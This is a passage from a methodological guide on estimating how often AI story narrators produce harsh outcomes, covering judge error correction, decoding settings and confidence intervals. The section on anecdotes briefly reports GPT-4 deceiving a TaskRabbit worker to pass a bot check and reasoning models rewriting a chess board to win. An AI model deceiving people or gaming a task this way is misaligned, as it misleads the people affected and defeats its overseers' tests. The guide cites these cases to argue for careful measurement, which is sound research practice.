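Here *p*ₖ is the share of continuations in class *k*, and the base-2 logarithm gives the entropy in bits. The entropy is 0 if every continuation falls in the same class, and 2.32 bits if five classes are equally common. Nour and colleagues averaged the entropy over each person's account. People who rated their own behaviour and communication as more eccentric tended to have higher averages, so what they would say next was harder for the model to predict.

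For the guards, the distribution in the rubric has an entropy of 1.98 bits. A second narrator might have the guards capture the character in 69 rollouts and a rescuer arrive in the other 31. Its outcome rate is also 69%, but its entropy is only 0.89 bits. Players would notice the difference, since no one dies in the second narrator's rollouts and there are only two endings. The full distribution shows both facts, but the entropy shows only that the endings are less varied.

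Entropy measures how varied the outcomes are, not how harsh they are. A narrator that kills the character in 31 of 100 rollouts and lets them through unharmed in the other 69 scores 0.89 bits, the same as one that does the reverse. Entropy is useful for checking whether a narrator falls back on a stock ending, or whether a change to the prompt has made the story more predictable. A single rate is enough to show how often the character dies. The full distribution of outcomes is usually the most informative way to detect softening, because a narrator can turn deaths into captures without changing the combined rate of deaths and captures.

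### How well judges agree

A model judge can read thousands of rollouts, but its labels need checking against people's. Ma and colleagues asked experts to review 100 final results for one narrator model. The experts disputed only four, all borderline cases in which the auditor had reported a contradiction of an established fact. This suggests that the auditor raised few false alarms, but it is weaker evidence about contradictions the auditor missed, because nearly all of that model's runs had ended in a reported conflict, and finding a miss would have meant rereading the earlier turns.

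The choice of auditor also affected the results. With the same narrator model, three auditors marked 26%, 32% and 41% of runs as breaking a plot commitment. Their figures for contradictions of fact were fairly close, at 60%, 64% and 67%.

Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, tested this kind of disagreement on a much larger scale. Seven models from different developers scored the question-and-answer sections of 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures, including sentiment, clarity and political risk. All seven had the same definitions, scales and instructions. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.52, where 1 means they ranked the calls identically. Only about a third of the variation in scores came from differences between calls that the models agreed on. The rest came in roughly equal parts from some models scoring higher overall and from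 models scoring particular calls differently.

The results for political risk show how wrong a rate could be. Two models scored more than 99% of calls at exactly zero, while the other five scored 12% to 42% of calls above zero. For one call, an OpenAI model scored the risk at 0.75 because of a discussion of tariffs. Alibaba's Qwen mentioned the same discussion but scored the risk at zero. Two judges of the guards scene could likewise both notice the arrow in the character's thigh but disagree about whether it is a lasting injury.

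More precise instructions did not solve the problem. Boustanifar and Mansouri asked the models to count specific items, such as names and dates, and divide by the number of words. Agreement on this measure was 0.23, the lowest of any, partly because the models counted words badly. When the researchers substituted the true word counts, agreement rose to 0.47. A judge should therefore only assign classes, and a program should do any arithmetic. The models' confidence did not help either, since pairs of models agreed slightly less on the judgments where both were confident.

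Averaging across all seven models ranked the calls reliably on ten of the 13 measures, but gave reliable score levels on only five. This is a problem for estimating outcome rates, because rates are levels. A panel of judges may correctly identify the harsher of two scenes and still get the rate of harsh outcomes wrong for both.

A plainly described death in a sword fight should be much easier to classify than political risk in an earnings call. The models were also inexpensive ones from 2025. When Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 of the calls with OpenAI and Google models from September 2026, agreement between the OpenAI and Google models rose from 0.37 to 0.61 on the counting task and from 0.68 to 0.73 on clarity. Agreement was high throughout only on sentiment. Judges would therefore probably agree more about how dark a story sounds than about what happened in it, which makes it tempting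 to score tone instead of outcome.

### Correcting the rate for judge error

If people have labelled some of the rollouts, the experimenter can measure the judge's errors and correct for them. Sensitivity is the share of truly harsh rollouts that the judge marks as harsh. Specificity is the share of the other rollouts that the judge marks as not harsh. The judge's observed rate mixes correct detections with false alarms:

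observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 and named after its two authors:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts this correction to language-model judges. It also discusses an extension to more than two categories, which a five-class rubric would need.

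Suppose the judge marks 12% of rollouts as harsh and has a sensitivity of 0.80. With a specificity of 0.95, the corrected rate is 0.07/0.75, or 9.3%. With a specificity of 0.90, it is 0.02/0.70, or 2.9%. A false positive rate of 10% instead of 5% therefore cuts the estimate by more than two thirds.

False alarms have such a large effect here because harsh outcomes are rare, so the judge has many harmless rollouts to mislabel. If the true rate is 3%, 30 of 1,000 rollouts are harsh and 970 are not. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 finds 24 of the harsh rollouts and wrongly marks 97 of the others as harsh. The observed rate is then 12.1%, and four out of five rollouts marked as harsh are false alarms. If the true rate is 69%, the same judge misses 138 harsh rollouts and raises only 31 false alarms, so the observed rate is too low, at 58.3%. This judge's two kinds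 of error cancel when the true rate is one third. The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If the specificity of 0.90 came from 100 human-labelled harmless rollouts, its standard error is about 3 percentage points. After dividing by 0.70, this alone adds about 4 points of standard error to the corrected rate of 2.9%, so the true rate might easily be zero. When harsh outcomes are rare, most of the human labelling should therefore go to harmless rollouts. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, for example ten cases of each kind, and using its error rates to decide how to divide the rest.

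Lee and colleagues treat the human labels as correct and assume that people have settled any disagreements by an agreed procedure. Settling them takes some work when the rollouts are fiction. Two people should label the same rollouts independently before anyone uses their labels to test a model. If they often disagree about what counts as lasting injury, the rubric needs another sentence to clarify it.

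*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this correction. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs taken from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. A judge with that specificity would label 3.2% of pairs similar even if none were. An observed rate below 3.2% would make the corrected rate negative, so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero in those cases.

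A judge that misses most harsh outcomes causes the opposite error. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes judges of automated transaction systems that detected only about a fifth of the defect patterns. At that sensitivity, an observed rate of 10% could correspond to a true rate between 29% and 56%, depending on the specificity. The paper offers that range only as a rough illustration, because the measured figure was for patterns, not individual turns. Its more general point is that a rate near zero from such a judge gives almost no information about the true rate. A judge that recognised explicit deaths but missed those where the scene fades to black could underestimate how often a narrator produces harsh outcomes.

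The judge's sensitivity can also vary with the narrator. Imagine that two narrators both harm the character in 40% of rollouts, but one describes the harm plainly and the other hints at it. The judge has a specificity of 0.95 for both, but a sensitivity of 0.90 for the plain narrator and 0.60 for the other. It therefore labels 39% of the plain narrator's rollouts as harsh and 27% of the other's. If the experimenter corrects both figures with the plain narrator's error rates, they become 40% and 26%, and the second narrator wrongly appears to harm the character less often.

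In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used real judges to compare how accurately two models answered exam questions. In one subject, the shared correction confidently favoured the wrong model. The problem gets worse as sensitivity + specificity − 1 gets smaller, because the correction divides by that number. In biology, one judge's value was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's, which is close to guessing. An experimenter comparing narrators therefore needs human labels for each narrator's rollouts. Fiedler also advises caution with any corrected figure when the divisor is small.

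## How temperature and other decoding settings change the outcome rate

A scene's outcome rate depends on the decoding settings, even with a perfect save and a perfect judge, because the settings change how often the narrator produces an unlikely continuation. Suppose a death depends on one word that has a 10% probability at temperature 1. The death then occurs in 13.8% of rollouts at temperature 1.2 and 6.0% at 0.8, the two temperatures suggested for the first Wayfarer.

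### Temperature and a single choice

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The temperature *T* divides each score before the conversion. If a token *w* has probability *p*(*w*) at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature *T* is

*q*(*w*) = *p*(*w*)^(1/*T*) / Σ *p*(*v*)^(1/*T*)

where the sum runs over all tokens *v*. Below 1, the exponent 1/*T* is greater than 1, which shrinks small probabilities by a larger factor than big ones. Above 1, it does the opposite. Greedy decoding, which programs usually offer as temperature 0, always takes the most probable token.

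Suppose a story about the guards depends on the word after "The captain". The word is "nods" with probability 0.9, and the character walks through the gate. It is "strikes" with probability 0.1, and the character dies. The odds against death are 9 to 1. Temperature raises these odds to the power 1/*T*, so at *T* = 0.5 they are 81 to 1. The last column of the table shows how often a character would die if the story contained ten separate choices like this one.

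| Temperature | Death at one choice | Death within ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 15.6% | 81.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 65.1% |
| 0.7 | 4.2% | 34.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Greedy | 0% | 0% |

A modest change in temperature can therefore have a large effect over a long horizon. The effect also depends on which branch is more probable. If "strikes" had a probability of 0.9 instead, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the death rate from 90% to 98.8%.

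### When many words lead to harm

Real choices involve thousands of tokens, and the effect of temperature depends on how the harsh probability is divided among them. Suppose one word has an 80% probability and leads to an escape, while the remaining 20% leads to harm. If that 20% belongs to a single word, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the rate of harm to 5.9%. If it is split among twenty words at 1% each, the same temperature reduces the rate to 0.3%, because each of those words is far less probable than the one that leads to an escape. A temperature of 1.3 raises the rate to 25.6% with the single word and to 40.7% with the twenty words.

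A narrator that has many ways to describe an injury and one stock way to describe an escape will therefore look much gentler at a low temperature. Lowering the temperature can also make a narrator look harsher. If one harsh word has a probability of 40% and twelve gentle words have 5% each, the rate of harm is 40% at temperature 1 but 84% at 0.5. Greedy decoding would choose the harsh word every time, even though the narrator spares the character 60% of the time at temperature 1.

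### Why sharpening words is not the same as sharpening stories

Lowering the temperature does not necessarily make the most probable stories more common, because the program applies temperature to one token at a time, without regard to how the story could continue. It can even move the outcome rate in the opposite direction from the one that favoring those stories would.

Suppose the nearest guard "lunges" with probability 0.55 and "hesitates" with probability 0.45. After "lunges", the story can continue in ten equally likely ways, and the character dies in all of them. After "hesitates", it can continue in only one way, and the character escapes. The escape is the most probable single story, at 45%, while each death has a probability of 5.5%. The total death rate at temperature 1 is 55%.

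Applying a temperature of 0.5 to each word raises the death rate to 0.55² / (0.55² + 0.45²), or 59.9%. The later ten-way choice has no effect, because ten equal probabilities stay equal at any temperature. Applying the same formula to whole stories gives

(10 × 0.055²) / (10 × 0.055² + 0.45²) = 13.0%

In this example, sharpening the distribution over each next word makes death slightly more common, but sharpening the distribution over whole stories makes it rare. Greedy decoding always produces a death, even though the most probable complete story is the escape.

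An experimenter can't predict from the formula alone whether a lower temperature will make harsh outcomes less frequent. A harsh outcome may depend on an improbable word in one scene and on the most probable word in another, and a long story contains many points where the choice of word can change the outcome. The only way to find out is to run the same frozen scene at two or more temperatures and compare the rates.

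### Top-p and min-p

Truncation sampling removes unlikely tokens, whereas temperature only makes them rarer or more common. At each step, truncation sets the probability of some tokens to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1 (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022, *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*). Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches *p*. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's.

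With top-p set to 0.9, the program never selects "strikes" for the captain. "Nods" already has a probability of 90%, so the program discards every other word, and the character never dies at this choice, however many rollouts the experimenter runs. If "strikes" had a probability of 11% instead of 10%, "nods" would fall below the threshold, the program would keep both words, and the death rate would be 11%. A difference of one percentage point between two narrators could therefore produce measured death rates of 0% and 11%.

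Hewitt and colleagues criticise top-p, which can discard a word with a probability of up to 1 − *p* merely because other words are more probable. In their example, GPT-2 large, an early OpenAI model, gave "Trump" a probability of 0.96 as the next word in a document that opens with "Donald", so top-p with *p* = 0.95 discards every other next word.

With min-p 0.1, by contrast, the cutoff for the captain's choice is 9%, a tenth of the most likely option's 90%, so "strikes" keeps its full 10% probability. In other cases, min-p can remove harmful options that top-p keeps. The next table shows how several settings affect the captain's choice and the two ways of dividing a 20% probability of harm.

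| Setting | One harsh word at 10% | One harsh word at 20% | Twenty harsh words at 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Temperature 0.5, no truncation | 1.2% | 5.9% | 0.3% |
| Temperature 1.3, no truncation | 15.6% | 25.6% | 40.7% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 0% | 20% | 11.1% |
| Temperature 1, min-p 0.1 | 10% | 20% | 0% |

In the last column, top-p keeps the gentle word and ten of the twenty harsh ones, for a total of exactly 90%. Min-p sets its cutoff at 8% and removes all twenty harsh words.

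Either method can also make harsh outcomes more common. If the captain's merciful nod has a probability of only 10%, top-p 0.9 removes it and the character always dies there. Truncation removes rare turns in the story, which in many scenes are the ones of interest. A rate of zero under truncation can mean that the model gives the harsh ending almost no probability, or that it gives the ending some probability at every step and the program discards it.

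### The order of temperature and truncation

A setting such as "temperature 1.3, top-p 0.9" is still ambiguous, because a program can apply the two in either order. If temperature comes first, the probabilities of the captain's two possible words become 84.4% and 15.6%. Neither word reaches 90% alone, so top-p keeps both and the death rate is 15.6%. If top-p comes first, it removes "strikes" before temperature can raise its probability, and the death rate is 0%.

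The order can also matter at low temperatures. With a temperature of 0.7 and min-p 0.1, applying temperature first reduces the probability of "strikes" to 4.2%, which is below the new cutoff of 9.6%, so the character never dies. Truncating first keeps the word, and temperature then reduces the death rate to 4.2%.

*Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that HuggingFace, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature before truncation, while llama.cpp truncates first by default. The researchers counted the tokens that each truncation method kept at a single step in one science-fiction story written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. With temperature applied first, raising it from 1 to 2 increased the number of tokens kept by top-p 0.9 from 4 to 51,845, and the number kept by min-p from 4 to 8. At the higher temperature,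 top-p therefore kept a large part of the vocabulary, including words that made no sense in the story.

To test whether these extra tokens caused the damage, Roush and colleagues chose the set of tokens at temperature 1 and applied the higher temperature only within that set. Text sampled with min-p then kept its usual quality up to a temperature of 3, whereas it had collapsed in the normal order. Text sampled with top-p improved only partly, because top-p admits many unlikely tokens at uncertain steps even at temperature 1.

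Default settings can add truncation that the experimenter did not choose. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) lists the llama.cpp defaults as temperature 0.8, top-k 40 (which keeps the 40 most probable tokens), top-p 0.95 and min-p 0.05. If truncation is applied before temperature, these settings would reduce the captain's 10% chance of striking to 6.0%, and would reduce a 4% chance to zero. It is safer to set every value explicitly, switch off any method the experiment does not need, and record the order in which the settings are applied.

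### When high temperature breaks the text

Raising the temperature makes rare harsh endings more likely, but past some point the model's output is no longer a story. La Rosa tested thirteen open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on two sets of questions with checkable answers. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3 without truncation, six models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions, and the other seven lost at most 10.

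Across the six models, the share of responses that ran to the length limit or contained no gradable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, so the change was not simply an increase in wrong answers. La Rosa had another language model label a sample of responses with the source model and temperature hidden. Every sampled Llama-3.1 response that hit the limit at temperature 1.3 was degenerate text, while those that hit it at 0.7 were all coherent but unfinished.

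A similar breakdown in a role-play would distort the outcome rate. Suppose that 60 of 100 rollouts end harshly at temperature 1, and that at 1.5, 35 rollouts turn into nonsense while the other 65 end harshly at the same rate as before, which gives 39 harsh endings. If a judge classed nonsense as "no consequence", the measured rate would fall from 60% to 39%, which would wrongly suggest that the narrator had become kinder. A judge could also count nonsense as a harsh outcome. La Rosa found that incoherent responses to arithmetic problems usually contained a number, which the grading program treated as a wrong answer. Similarly, a judge that looks for words such as "blood" and "dead" could find a death in a page of random words.

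Reporting unreadable rollouts separately avoids both errors. Dropping them from the calculation works less well, because long stories have more chances to break down than short ones. If characters in a scene tend to die late, the remaining rollouts will contain too few deaths.

La Rosa did not test open-ended writing, so the 1.3 threshold may not apply to fiction. Roush and colleagues had ten models write 16,000 tokens from each of several fiction prompts, and a language model graded successive passages out of 10. At temperature 1, scores began at about 5 and fell to about 2.5 with every truncation method. At temperature 2, text written with top-p or without truncation scored between 1 and 2 from the first passage onward, and the researchers describe it as word salad. The decline at temperature 1 is also a concern for long rollouts, but the researchers prevented the models from ending their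 stories, and stories forced past their natural end probably get worse.

One truncation method, top-*n*σ, avoided the collapse. It keeps tokens whose logits lie within *n* standard deviations of the highest logit, and temperature does not change which tokens those are. With *n* set to 1, its text scored almost the same at temperature 2 as at temperature 1. But at a typical step it kept only one token, so it would probably remove many of the rare harsh turns that an experimenter raised the temperature to find.

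The temperature at which a model breaks down also depends on its training. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B differ only in post-training, yet La Rosa measured a loss on MMLU-Pro of 19 points for Hermes and 38 for Llama. An experimenter comparing two narrators at a high temperature could easily mistake such a gap for a difference in harshness. A small pilot at two temperatures, counting unreadable stories and stories that hit the length limit, would reveal the problem before scoring begins.

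### Evidence from refusals

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how temperature affects whether models refuse or comply with harmful requests. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) each answered 876 requests with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

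A request counts as a flip if its five responses at a given temperature do not all have the same label. The flip rate, averaged over the four models, was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
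| 1 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

The instability was concentrated in ambiguous requests. Larsen sorted the requests into categories by keyword and classed 89.3% of those about copyrighted material as unstable across temperatures and seeds, and none of the fifteen about self-harm. The role-play equivalent of a copyright request would be a scene in which death and survival are both plausible.

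This is good evidence that a single response can misrepresent a model, and that the risk grows with temperature. It does not show whether a higher temperature makes outcomes harsher, because a flip only means that the outcomes differed between rollouts. Five rollouts of a scene will include both harsh and other outcomes 41% of the time, whether the scene's outcome rate is 10% or 90%. In Larsen's data, flips were most common at temperature 1, but full compliance was lowest there, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some responses at that temperature may have been too incoherent to help with the request.

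Refusals also differ from story outcomes in ways that limit the comparison. A model often commits to refusing in its first few words, while a character's fate can stay open for pages. Developers train models specifically to refuse harmful requests, and a guard's decision to attack with a sword may not be the same kind of choice. The flip rates for these small models are therefore weak evidence of how much temperature would change the death rate in a role-play. They are a reason to measure that change, and to measure the death rate itself instead of counting flips.

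### Why temperature 0 can still give different stories

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so sampling can't explain Larsen's 7.8% at temperature 0. The judge explains part of it. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, yet Claude Haiku, judging at temperature 1, gave mixed labels to nine of these sets. Anyone using a model as a judge should therefore check its settings as well as the narrator's, and score some rollouts twice.

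The responses themselves also varied. Llama produced five identical responses for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 for only 17.6%. The likely cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by adding 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027 in BF16, a common 16-bit format. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives a sum just large enough to round the total up to that value. If they are added to 1 one at a time, each is rounded away and the total stays at 1.

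On a shared server, the order of additions depends on how many requests the server processes together (the batch size), which changes with load. Willison (2025) quotes a post by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that attributes most of the variation between runs to these changes in batch size. Thinking Machines Lab also published replacement routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. SGLang has built on these routines to offer repeatable output, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

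The differences between runs are tiny, but greedy decoding can magnify them. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the next word in a model's response could be either "know" or "have". In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. The two responses were identical until that word, then diverged. In a role-play with a similar near-tie between "nods" and "strikes", a change in server load could determine whether a character survives.

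The effect was largest for models that reason at length, because a long response contains more near-ties. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. For one reasoning model on competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of accuracy across these combinations was about 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32, a more precise 32-bit format.

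In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 50 times under each configuration, with different questions sharing the batch, and compared the probability of each token up to the point where the responses diverged. Probabilities near 0 or 1 barely changed, while those between about 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, and more so in larger batches. This follows from how a model converts logits into probabilities. A small change in a logit has the most effect when two tokens have similar logits, which in a story happens where the plot could develop in more than one way.

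Fu and colleagues point out that these shifts also affect sampling at higher temperatures, but they should usually distort an outcome rate less there than under greedy decoding. If the probability of "strikes" falls from 50.1% to 49.9%, the death rate falls by 0.2 percentage points at temperature 1, but from 100% to 0% under greedy decoding. Shifts in both directions also tend to cancel over many rollouts. They could bias a comparison if all the rollouts for one narrator ran on a busy server and all those for another ran on a quiet one, so it is sensible to alternate between the two narrators.

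Repeated rollouts at temperature 0 are therefore a poor way to estimate an outcome rate. If 30 of 100 such rollouts end in death, at least one choice of word was nearly tied, and variation in the server's arithmetic produced the choice that led to death 30 times. This does not mean the model gives death a probability of 30%.

### Models that do not accept these settings

Experimenters cannot vary temperature on several current models. According to Anthropic's migration guide, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, including Opus 5, return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. The same applies to Sonnet 5. A script written for an earlier Claude model may still change these settings and fail on its first rollout.

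Anthropic recommends using the prompt to guide these models instead. That is a reasonable substitute in an application but not in a rollout experiment, because an instruction to be unpredictable changes the role-play state. The model may add plot twists rather than draw more often from the less likely continuations of the original scene.

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons, not how the program draws tokens, so it isn't a substitute either. Its levels also differ between models. Anthropic notes that Opus 5.5 tends to reason more per turn than Opus 5 at the same effort level, so comparing the two at "high" effort doesn't hold the amount of reasoning constant.

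These limits leave only the default setting usable. In July 2026, La Rosa recorded a default temperature of 1.0 in the API references of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Rollouts at that default may be close to the model's own distribution if the service does not truncate it, but an outside experimenter cannot easily check whether it does.

### Choosing settings for the question

To measure what players experience, an experimenter should use the same settings as the game, including any truncation and the order in which the program applies temperature and truncation. If AI Dungeon runs a narrator at temperature 1.2, the outcome rate at 1.2 is the one that matters to its players, even if every other temperature gives a different rate. An experimenter can still measure this rate on a hosted model that accepts only its default settings, as long as the game uses those defaults too.

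Temperature 1 with no truncation is the natural choice for studying the model itself, because it leaves the probabilities as the model produced them. The share of harsh rollouts then estimates the total probability that the model gives to harsh stories. These settings are also the best starting point for testing whether post-training has made a narrator softer, since top-p could remove a harsh branch in one model and keep a slightly more probable one in another. However, they also preserve the model's mistakes. In La Rosa's tests, Llama-3.1-8B had already lost about 8 points on MMLU-Pro by temperature 1, so unreadable stories from small models are worth counting even at this setting.

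Running the same scene with the game's decoding settings and again at temperature 1 without truncation can show why harsh outcomes are missing. Suppose a game uses top-p 0.9 and its players never see the captain strike. If he strikes in 10% of rollouts at temperature 1 without truncation, the developer can make strikes occur in the game by changing the decoding settings, without retraining the narrator. If he never strikes under those settings either, changing the truncation will not help, and the cause is more likely to be the model or its instructions.

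## From one transcript to a rate, and how many rollouts that takes

A transcript in which the guards kill the character proves that the narrator can produce that death from that state under those decoding settings, but it gives almost no information about how often the death occurs. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. For one harsh outcome in one rollout, the exact interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. It excludes rates below 2.5% because a harsh outcome on the first attempt would be too unlikely at those rates, and it extends to 100% because the result is consistent with even the highest rates.

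That calculation assumes the player would have reported the rollout however it ended. Suppose the guards kill the character in 5% of rollouts, and a player uses the retry button to generate 20 versions of the scene. The chance that the character dies in at least one version is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the player posts only that version, readers see one death in one rollout, just as they would if the character died every time. Adding "once in 20 tries" to the post would change the exact interval to between 0.1% and 25%, which at least rules out a narrator that usually kills the character.

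### The case against anecdote

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) objects to this kind of evidence in research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with human ones. It compares the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes, in which researchers noted down the most impressive signs they saw. The best known came from Washoe, a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Nobody had worked out how often such an apt pair of signs would turn up by chance.

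The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped to confirm the results. He recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. When he counted the signs and replayed the videos, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Funding for the research collapsed after he published.

People who repeat an anecdote also often leave out the conditions that produced it. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the model trying to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a site for small jobs, and deceiving the worker to get past a test meant to keep out bots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that people who cite the story often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. A screenshot of a character's death has the same weakness if it leaves out the system prompt, which may have specified a merciless narrator.

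Summerfield and colleagues also cite a paper on chess, which reported that two reasoning models "often" hacked the game when they faced a strong opponent, although one had tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games and the other in 8%. They recommend that researchers who present a striking example also report how often the behaviour occurred and under what circumstances.

A single transcript is still useful, because an experimenter can count only the outcomes that someone has thought to define. For example, someone has to read a transcript in which the narrator cancels the player's charge before anyone can add a class for that outcome to the rubric, and one such transcript is enough.

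Summerfield and colleagues agree that anecdotes are useful for drawing attention to possible risks and worst cases, but argue that the behaviour has to recur before anyone can interpret it. They compare a single case to a tennis player once calling an opponent's good serve out, which could be cheating or an honest mistake. Only a pattern of calls can distinguish the two.

A surprising transcript is therefore a good reason to start counting how often that outcome occurs. This is much easier with a language model, whose state an experimenter can restore and sample from again, than with a chimpanzee like Washoe, who could see her first swan only once.

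### Intervals for small counts

The table gives 95% intervals for several results, calculated in three ways.

| Harsh outcomes | Wilson | Exact | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 21% to 100% | 2.5% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 16% | 0% to 17% | 0% to 0% |
| 3 of 20 | 5% to 36% | 3% to 38% | −1% to 31% |
| 30 of 200 | 11% to 21% | 10% to 21% | 10% to 20% |

Three harsh outcomes in 20 rollouts and 30 in 200 both give an estimate of 15%. The first result is compatible with a narrator that harms the character in about 5% of rollouts and with one that does so in more than a third. The width of the Wilson interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rollouts, so ten times as many rollouts make it about a third as wide.

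The normal approximation is the formula in most introductory textbooks. For an observed share *p̂* in *n* rollouts, it is

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

The part after 1.96 is the standard error, which measures how much the share would vary from one set of rollouts to the next. The formula calculates it from the observed share, so if no rollout ends harshly, *p̂* is 0, the standard error is 0, and the interval implies complete certainty that the character is safe.

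In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how often this and other intervals contain the true rate. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 experiments for each rate at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 trials. Even with 100 trials, the normal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

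That average is taken over the full range of rates, and the approximation does far worse on rare outcomes. If a harsh outcome has a true rate of 1%, it will never occur in 37% of experiments with 100 rollouts. For those experiments, the approximation gives an interval of zero width at 0%, which excludes the true rate.

The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed share. It keeps every rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed share. With *z* = 1.96, the limits are

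(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the binomial distribution directly. It excludes a rate if, at that rate, a count at least as high as the observed one would occur less than 2.5% of the time, or if a count at least as low would. This guarantees at least 95% coverage but usually makes the interval wider than necessary.

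Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson or a Bayesian interval that starts by assuming all rates are equally likely. For 3 of 20, the Bayesian interval is also 5% to 36%. They consider the exact interval too wide for general use, but it is still the better choice for one or two rollouts, where Wilson's approximation can fail badly. For example, if the only rollout is harsh, Wilson's interval starts at 21%. If the true rate is 20%, the interval therefore misses it in one experiment out of five.

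When none of *n* rollouts ends harshly, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit of 3/*n* on the true rate, with 95% confidence. At the limit, *n* harmless rollouts in a row would happen only 5% of the time. That rate solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and for small *p* the solution is close to 3/*n*. With 20 rollouts the rule gives 15%, slightly below the 17% in the table because it puts the whole 5% error on one side. With 50 rollouts, the number of imagined chapters that Fong and colleagues generated for each real one, it gives 6%, so a protagonist who survives all 50 could still die in about one continuation out of 17.

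### How many rollouts to run

The right number depends on what the experimenter wants to learn. To estimate a rate near *p* to within a margin *d*, the normal approximation is good enough for planning:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

Estimating a rate near 10% with a margin of error of 5 percentage points takes about 140 rollouts. If 14 of the 140 end harshly, the Wilson interval is 6% to 16%.

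Comparing two narrators takes more. Statisticians usually choose a sample large enough to give 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of rollouts for each narrator is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the two values that correspond to 95% confidence and 80% power. Distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 rollouts per narrator.

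If the aim is only to find out whether an outcome ever occurs, the calculation behind the rule of three gives the number of rollouts needed. For example, an outcome that occurs in 1% of rollouts has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 299 rollouts.

| Purpose | Rollouts |
|---|---|
| Estimate a rate near 10% to within 5 points | about 140 |
| Estimate a rate near 50% to within 5 points | about 385 |
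| Estimate a rate near 10% to within 2 points | about 865 |
| Tell 10% from 20% | about 200 per narrator |
| Tell 10% from 15% | just under 700 per narrator |
| Tell 1% from 2% | about 2,300 per narrator |
| See a 1% outcome at least once | 299 |
| See a 0.1% outcome at least once | about 3,000 |

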